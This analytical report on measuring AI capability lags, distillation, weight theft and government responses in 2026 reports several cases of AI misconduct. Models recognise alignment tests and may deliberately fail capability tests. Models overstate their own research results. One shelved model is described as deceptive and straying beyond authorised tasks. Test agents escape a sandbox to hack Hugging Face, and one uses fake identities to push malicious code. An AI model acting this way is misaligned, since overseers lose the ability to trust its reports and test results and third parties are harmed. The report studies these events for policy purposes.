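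Two estimates date from December. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind. Sebastian Raschka, a language model research engineer, finds that most major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). The newest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model that was 64 days old.

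| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, general, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, general, December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 | Raschka, in HeadTopics |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American, general, average since 2023 | 7 (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
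| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American, general, May 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and American, July 2026 | 6 in general, 4 in cyber | CAISI |
| Chinese and American, general, December 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |

Comparisons between open and closed models overlap with comparisons between Chinese and American models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They would overlap less if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, or if an American company published the weights of a frontier model.

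The table does not show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range and comes from different tests. On Epoch's general index, the open-weight lag grew slightly, from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. Following one method over time is a better way to detect change than comparing the latest figure with an older one from another source.

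### One model, two lags

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models depends on which benchmarks are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

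CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

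The individual results show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford competition mathematics (public) | 96% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs (public) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages (secret) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles (public) | 32% | 71% |

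Mathematics results alone can make China appear to have caught up, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks and the questions may leak into the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. But whether a benchmark is public doesn't fully explain the difference, since the hacking puzzles are public too. They are much harder than the mathematics, which leaves more room for a better model to pull ahead.

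Gaps measured in percentages are even less reliable than gaps measured in months. In April, Stanford University's annual AI Index said the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). CAISI published its estimate of eight months about two weeks later. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on a single benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A 3% gap could represent a few weeks of progress on a benchmark where scores are rising quickly, or more than a year on one where nearly every model gets full marks.

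Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers run the tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to optimise their performance. Epoch thinks it may have underestimated the gap because its index relies on public benchmarks and leaves out unreleased models.

### Distance, time and absolute capability

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows the cyber gap between American and Chinese models widening, but a month later AISI found it narrowing. Both findings can be right, because CNAS compares scores on one benchmark and its newest Chinese model dates from January, while AISI measured the gap in months and tested models from April and June.

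The gap in scores can also grow while the lag in months shrinks, because it depends on how fast the leader is improving:

gap in points = leader's speed × lag

If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year and the lag falls to four months, the follower trails by about 9 points. This is bad news both for people who fear a runaway leader and for people who need time to prepare for the spread of a given capability, because the capability gap has grown while the lag has shrunk.

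Remler mainly argues that governments should focus less on who is ahead and more on what Chinese systems can already do. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. Remler also thinks policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

The reaction to Kimi K3 supports this argument. Two days after its release, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a test of front-end web coding. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind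 of break-in, while the best models achieved it in an average of 20.

Kimi K3 was a false alarm about China having caught up, but it gave good reason to worry that a dangerous capability was about to spread. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, although the network had no active defenders. The model's safeguards did not stop the attack, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days.

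No agreed standard exists for how short a lag should cause alarm or how long a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that more is always better. If so, no measured lag could be reassuring. A fixed test, such as completing the simulated network attack in half of all attempts, at least gives a definite result.

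### Distillation and theft

A follower can catch up much faster through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic said it had noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The provider can therefore get some warning of a large campaign, but a small one would be much harder to notice. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged about 670 exchanges each, so two such accounts could collect the 1,000 examples that some researchers have used for distillation.

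It isn't clear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. scaling01 says only that distillation must account for some of it. Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American developers' scores since the autumn of 2025, which is consistent with large-scale distillation. But scaling01 also suggests several other possible explanations, including that it is easier to catch up than to lead.

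Uneven abilities give outsiders only weak evidence that a model was distilled from another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber exploits. This is plausible, since American companies try to block dangerous requests and a follower would therefore have fewer such answers to learn from. But tuning a model to popular benchmarks would produce a similar pattern.

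A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months as American companies crack down on distillation and chip controls tighten. If the lag does grow, distillation probably mattered, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of the chip controls.

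Stealing a model's weights reduces the thief's lag to almost nothing. The best-known public cases are leaks of less important models. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In early 2024 the weights of a Mistral model appeared online, and the French company said a customer's employee had leaked them.

The public learned of both cases because the files were posted openly. A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep quiet and run it on its own computers. Outsiders would be unlikely to get to test the model, and might notice only indirect signs, such as a service much better than its owner's known compute could explain, or the victim suddenly tightening its security. If they could test it, the stolen model would do as well on secret benchmarks as on public ones, unlike most distilled models.

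### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, issued a public forecast about the spread of cyber capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*, reported it on 23 June. The agencies said that AI models capable of serious cyber harm were months away from being publicly available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. (Axios dates the warning to April.)

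The forecast is difficult to score because it left "serious harm" and "public availability" undefined and gave no number of months. On one reading, which counts paid access as public availability, it had already come true. AISI named GPT-5.5 as one of two models that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen, and OpenAI had been selling access to it since April. But OpenAI can monitor and ban its customers. The more worrying reading is that anyone would soon be able to download such a model and remove its safeguards.

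On that reading, events have partly confirmed the forecast. Kimi K3's single success against the simulated network came a month after the warning. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each. This is an example of the adaptation buffer running out, because attackers can now use the information in a published fix more quickly than before.

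The most advanced capability does not seem to have spread yet. GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, probably before the April jump. These test results do not measure how many criminals have used the models or how much damage they have done. The agencies were right about the direction and roughly right about the speed, but they would deserve more credit if they had named a test and a date.

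Remler came closer to doing so. The CNAS report said Chinese models could begin completing non-trivial cyber tasks without human guidance in 2026, and Kimi K3 arguably did in July.

### Signs that a leader is pulling away

The opposite danger is that one developer automates its AI research and leaves everyone else behind. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds, based on a workshop with 20 experts.

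A developer crosses the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its software research more than losing half its engineers and researchers would. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code the agents write, whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find the agents.

Most of this information is available only to the developer. The share of code written by AI is probably the easiest number to publish but the least useful, because it cannot exceed 100% and could get close to that while people still choose every experiment. It would be more informative for a company to randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without its latest model and measure how long each takes.

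AI agents cross the second threshold when they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and little compute. Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. That is still an enormous amount, so a small group that stole the agents might not have enough compute to do this. But security becomes especially important once this threshold is crossed, because a thief with enough chips would have a model that kept improving after the theft.

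Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. They also say that most of the safety measures they recommend take more than two years to prepare, so a warning when a developer crosses a threshold would come too late.

Outsiders have to rely on the results of research, such as how fast the frontier advances. Epoch's trend of 14 points a year is a baseline. If AI doubled that to 28 points, the extra progress would take almost three months to exceed the margin of error for a single model, about 3 points. Observers would then have to wait for a public release to measure it.

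By June 2026 there was little sign of one company pulling away on this index. Anthropic's best public model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's scored 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Direct tests of research ability could give an earlier warning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

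An earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), reached a similar conclusion. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

These results come from only a few tasks, and the models tested are already out of date. Two newer models did better on Epoch's test, though neither fully solved it. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores partly reflect memory. A test that depends on a secret discovery may be useful for only one generation of models.

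Results in mathematics suggest that AI can now do some kinds of original research extremely well. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician at the company, according to Understanding AI. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras. AI research may be harder to automate, because a computer can check a proof immediately, whereas a new training method may need weeks of expensive experiments. Still, it would be badly wrong to conclude from the 15% and 2% that AI is incapable of original research.

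Some experts expect much broader abilities soon. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028. The forecast does not cover whether one developer would get there far ahead of the others.

### What the tests miss

Outsiders may be unable to test the most capable model in the world. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A lag measured from the public release would be about three and a half months shorter than one measured from the first internal use.

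Including one such model can also change the apparent trend. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index have been rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, compared with about 14 for OpenAI. Whether Anthropic seems to be pulling away therefore depends partly on Mythos Preview, which most people could not use and whose score scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own index.

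If a leader stopped releasing its best models, the measured lag would shrink as followers caught up with its older ones. The lag could therefore shrink even when the leader was further ahead than ever. Outside testers need access to the leader's internal models to know whether followers are really catching up, unless a law requires the company to report on those models.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. In CAISI's July results, all five models scored 95% or more on all three mathematics tests. Including such tests in an average makes models look more alike. Researchers can write harder tests, but to keep the record continuous they also have to retest old models, which some companies withdraw from use.

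A newer problem is that models may recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, although the finding does not prove that it behaved differently as a result.

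Suppose that testers run 500 cases and that in 480 of them the model considers whether it is being tested, leaving only 20 in which it doesn't. Even if the model behaves well in all 20, it could still misbehave in up to about 14% of such cases. Its reasoning might also leave out some of its suspicions, in which case even fewer than 20 cases would be usable.

The finding concerns tests of behaviour, and its effect on tests of capability is less clear. A model could deliberately fail a hacking test to seem harmless, which would make the measured lag wrong. For now, tuning to benchmarks is probably a larger source of error when comparing developers, and it makes followers look stronger than they are.

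### Ranking the measures

The ranking below is a judgement based on how early each measure gives warning and how well it would distinguish a dangerous shift from normal progress. The first seven measures track the spread of capability, and the last three track whether a leader is pulling away.

| Measure | Lead time | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | | |
| 1. A closed model first passes a fixed test of a dangerous capability | Roughly 4 to 11 months before open-weight models | High |
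| 2. An open-weight model passes the same test | None, or days if testers get it before the weights are published | High |
| 3. A provider detects a large distillation campaign | Weeks or months before the follower's release | Medium |
| 4. The lag changes on private benchmarks chosen in advance | None | Medium |
| 5. A company or government confirms a theft of weights | Usually none | High if it happens, but its absence means little |
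| 6. The lag changes on public benchmarks | None | Low to medium |
| 7. A follower tops a popular leaderboard | None | Low |
| **A leader pulling away** | | |
| 1. Controlled comparisons show AI greatly speeding up a developer's research | Possibly months | High |
| 2. A developer's internal models get further ahead of its public ones | Weeks or months | Medium |
| 3. One developer rises above the public trend and its rivals do not | None, and probably months late | Medium |

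Government institutes could produce the best measure of spread now, because they already test closed models for dangerous capabilities. They could announce when a model first passes a fixed test and use the latest forward-looking lag to estimate when a downloadable model will pass it too. The estimate would fail if someone stole the weights, but in most other cases it would give defenders a rough deadline.

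The two earliest measures of a leader pulling away depend on information that only the developer has. Outsiders can use the third measure, but a company that has automated its research might have little reason to release the model that would reveal its lead.

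## What government and company conduct reveals, and why the actors do not stay fixed

Outsiders can rarely test a developer's unreleased models, but they can watch what companies and governments do with them. The six cases below, all from 2026, are doctrinal or behavioural signs, so they bear more directly on intent than chip counts do. They are also easier to explain away, because each could mean that a state is tightening its control over frontier AI, that companies or states are racing harder, or that someone is taking ordinary care with a dangerous product.

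### The gated release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that less careful people would soon have similar abilities. The company did not plan to release this model to the public, but hoped to release similar ones once it had better safeguards.

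On this account, the release was cautious, but it also concentrated power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper observing that a private company now had powerful ways to exploit almost every well-known software project. Thieves also had a stronger incentive to steal the weights. Both readings can be right, so analysts should record a company's motives separately from the effects of its actions.

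Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with strong safeguards. If the company had been racing, it might have kept the first model to itself, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may also have prompted it.

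Anthropic's continued restrictions on the versions with fewer safeguards are better evidence of caution, because they presumably reduce its sales. Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organisations, and since October security professionals have had to apply for one of three levels of access. It would be even stronger evidence if Anthropic kept its limits when a rival released an equally capable model without them. Outsiders would also need to know how much Anthropic's researchers gained from using the model before anyone else.

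### The June export restrictions

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

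According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

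Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the restrictions did not keep this ability from anyone, and the report was a false alarm about the spread of a dangerous capability.

The Commerce Department's extension of export controls to advanced AI models was a stronger sign of state control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three opinions it published between 2009 and 2014 had suggested otherwise. The government could now try the same approach with any developer.

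Some constraints remained after the US lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" here could mean a security fix or something much broader.

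Still, ordinary caution explains a good deal. The controls lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A government looking for a pretext to take over would have had little reason to lift them so soon. Racing is a weaker explanation, because the order also cut off American customers. In the next such case, a published rule with the same technical threshold for every developer would suggest caution, while more private letters to individual companies, with conditions unrelated to security, would suggest that the government wants control.

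Outsiders might easily have missed the order. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, and the public learned of it that day only because Anthropic announced it. If the order had concerned a model used only inside the company, and the company had kept quiet, outsiders would have seen no sign of it. The lack of other known orders like this one is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

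Tighter control in one country may also encourage spread elsewhere. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If European governments now fund a frontier developer, the June order will have helped create a new holder.

### A voluntary order

Ten days before the export letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

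Trump had called off an earlier signing on 21 May. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to get in the way of America's lead. The early testing itself looks like caution, but his remark supports the racing interpretation. So does a memorandum he issued three days after the order, which told officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

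An analyst relying on the order's text would have expected little government intervention and been surprised within two weeks. How officials treat a developer that declines to take part will be more informative. The scheme is voluntary if they leave that developer alone, but voluntary only in name if they soon send it an export letter. OpenAI cooperated in June, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request before launching it publicly in July.

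The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if it covers too few models or if 30 days is too short. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models it covers, so outsiders cannot check the threshold. Government testing could also delay American releases by a month, which would make Chinese models appear to be catching up even if they had not improved.

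### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had started earlier, over a different issue. The department wanted to use Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In letters dated 3 March, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

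The government essentially explains its decision as a customer's ordinary caution. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations, and that the dispute was about contract terms, not the company's views on AI safety. A federal appeals court accepted this by two votes to one in September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

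The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. In August, a judge in California had sided with Anthropic in a separate case about broader restrictions.

One way to tell these readings apart is to see how the Pentagon treats another supplier with the same limits in its contract. If it accepts them, the designation looks like punishment. If it demands the same terms from every supplier, it is following a purchasing policy, although one that gives the military more say over what companies build. A military rushing to use AI before its rivals might make the same demand, so racing also remains a possible explanation.

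The legal position may still change, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposes the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The result will affect how much pressure any future government can put on any developer.

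### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order in June did almost the opposite, restricting that remote use. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports.

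The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Beijing may also want to keep its best models at home now that they are only months behind the leaders, or to influence what its companies publish. It could also use the controls as leverage in negotiations over American restrictions.

The companies' behaviour should show whether the state or a commercial motive is delaying the release of weights. If several Chinese companies began waiting months to publish their weights, rather than the days Moonshot planned for Kimi K3, while their paid services kept improving, the state would probably be holding the weights back. Open-weight models would then fall further behind the frontier, while the lag of Chinese models overall stayed the same. If only one company waited, its reason would more likely be commercial.

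ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registrations give Beijing an early view of what is about to spread abroad, and foreign analysts have nothing comparable.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

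Cancelling a release costs money and is embarrassing, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise to be careful. But a company that shelves a product may keep using the model internally. If OpenAI's researchers kept working with GPT-6.1 Astra, the gap between the company's internal and public models would have grown, which is a possible sign that a leading company is extending its lead.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The company may have fixed the problem, or competition may have led it to lower its standards. To find out, an outside auditor could compare the two models on the same tests, using the pass marks OpenAI set before it saw the results. The auditor could also check whether staff had lost access to the older model. State control seems the least likely explanation, since Jain attributed the decision to the company's own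 standards.

### Adding the events together

These events can easily look like a trend. Suppose an observer starts 2026 with a 10% chance that the American government is moving to take control of frontier developers, and thinks the Pentagon's designation, the export order and the request to OpenAI are each twice as likely if this is true than if it is false. Doubling the odds for each event raises the probability to 47%.

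But the export order and the request to OpenAI came from the same administration within two weeks, and both arose from fear of AI hacking. Counting them as one piece of evidence lowers the probability of a takeover attempt to 31%. If the government would also be half as likely to lift the controls so quickly if it were attempting a takeover as if it were not, the probability falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an observer could mistake responses to one worry about cyberattacks for a pattern of state control.

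### Reports that the law requires

The public learned about most of these events because someone announced them, sued or talked to a reporter. State laws now require developers to disclose other signals. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

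Published frameworks give analysts a baseline. Once a company has stated what it will do when a model becomes dangerous, analysts can see when it weakens that commitment. A company that loosens its rules a week after a rival's launch is probably responding to competition.

Incident reports have narrow coverage. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights and quietly ran the model might hurt nobody for years. The developer would not have to report the theft during that time, even though it may be the most important proliferation event of all. Reports go to a state office, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary.

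Warning systems should collect reports from likely victims as well as from developers, because a developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with limited internet access when the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the week before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The agents took more than 17,000 actions, according to the Oman Observer, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own.

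Coverage is much worse in most other countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment left out military AI. If analysts only count reports, the United States may look like the most dangerous place for AI just because its companies have to report more.

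### Disclosing capabilities before they cause harm

Incident reports usually come after something has gone wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to share warnings earlier. It borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public.

Under the proposal, a developer or outside researcher who finds that a model can do something dangerous reports it privately to a coordinator in government. The coordinator decides whether it is serious and passes it to people who can prepare. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer finds a new hacking ability in a model before releasing it, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Such reporting would start the adaptation buffer as early as possible.

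Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If companies don't know what they have to report, they may report too little or, to avoid liability, so much that the coordinator cannot find the important cases.

The United States has only parts of such a system. The Biden administration's 2023 order required some developers to report on their models' capabilities, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearing house for software flaws, which is useful to defenders but does not collect reports on what models can do. The voluntary testing scheme collects that information, but only for models whose developers take part.

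The choice of coordinator affects how much people report. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, as coordinator. The bureau has relevant experience, but a developer might hesitate to tell it anything after June, when one report about a fairly minor weakness led to the worldwide withdrawal of a product. A coordinator without the power to restrict products would probably receive more reports, and rivals would have less reason to misuse it.

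The disclosure proposal is also limited to American companies, law and government. It would not cover a Chinese developer or a secret military project. The weekly council proposed in the Oman Observer would fill part of this gap by also considering intelligence about foreign and open-weight models, but its assessments would be classified.

### Developers that merge, split and change hands

Reporting laws and most lists of indicators start from named companies, which works only if those companies stay roughly the same. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all founded in 2021 or later, so a 2020 list of frontier developers would have included none of them.

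Companies can also leave the frontier without closing. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build leading models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. A developer can also become part of another company, as xAI has with SpaceX.

Changes like these make a count of holders misleading. If two of five leading companies merge, the count falls to four, although nobody has lost any capability. If ten researchers leave a leading company to start a new one, the count stays the same until they train a competitive model, even though their knowledge has already spread. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

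States are not single actors either. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Pentagon upheld its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the same week that Trump signed an order on working with AI companies. One department considered Anthropic's models too restricted to rely on, and ten days after the order another considered them too dangerous for foreigners to use. These views are compatible, but an analyst asking what the United States intended to do about Anthropic would have found more than one answer.

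### Models and agents that nobody controls

The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 switched off worldwide within hours by sending a letter, because only Anthropic and its cloud partners were running it. A letter can't switch off an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, because everyone who has downloaded it holds a copy. With so many holders, it also makes little sense to ask what the holder intends. Analysts can still watch what the model can do and how quickly defenders are preparing.

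AI agents raise a different problem because they can do things their operators neither ordered nor expected. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given several models a hacking challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

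In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When a volunteer maintainer objected, the agent used fake identities to press for approval. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. But in a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

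The main lesson for anyone watching other states is that tracing an attack to a government does not prove the government intended it. The attack came from a British government institute, but no British official had intended it. If an agent from such a laboratory broke into a Chinese data centre, Chinese analysts would have good technical evidence of a British operation and would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was deliberate. Under the theory of deterrence by sabotage, a cyberattack on a rival's AI project is an early step towards war, so this mistake could be very dangerous.

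Hugging Face handled a similar problem well. Its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory was behind the attack because the agent was so sophisticated. It might as easily have suspected a hostile state. Governments could reduce the risk of wrongly suspecting a state by agreeing on a quick, private way to ask each other whether an attack came from a runaway agent, although a state that had ordered the attack would have a reason to claim falsely that it did.

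### Nuclear actors changed too

The set of nuclear states was less stable than this comparison might suggest. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in four countries instead of one. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Analysts who had spent decades studying one government had to understand several new ones.

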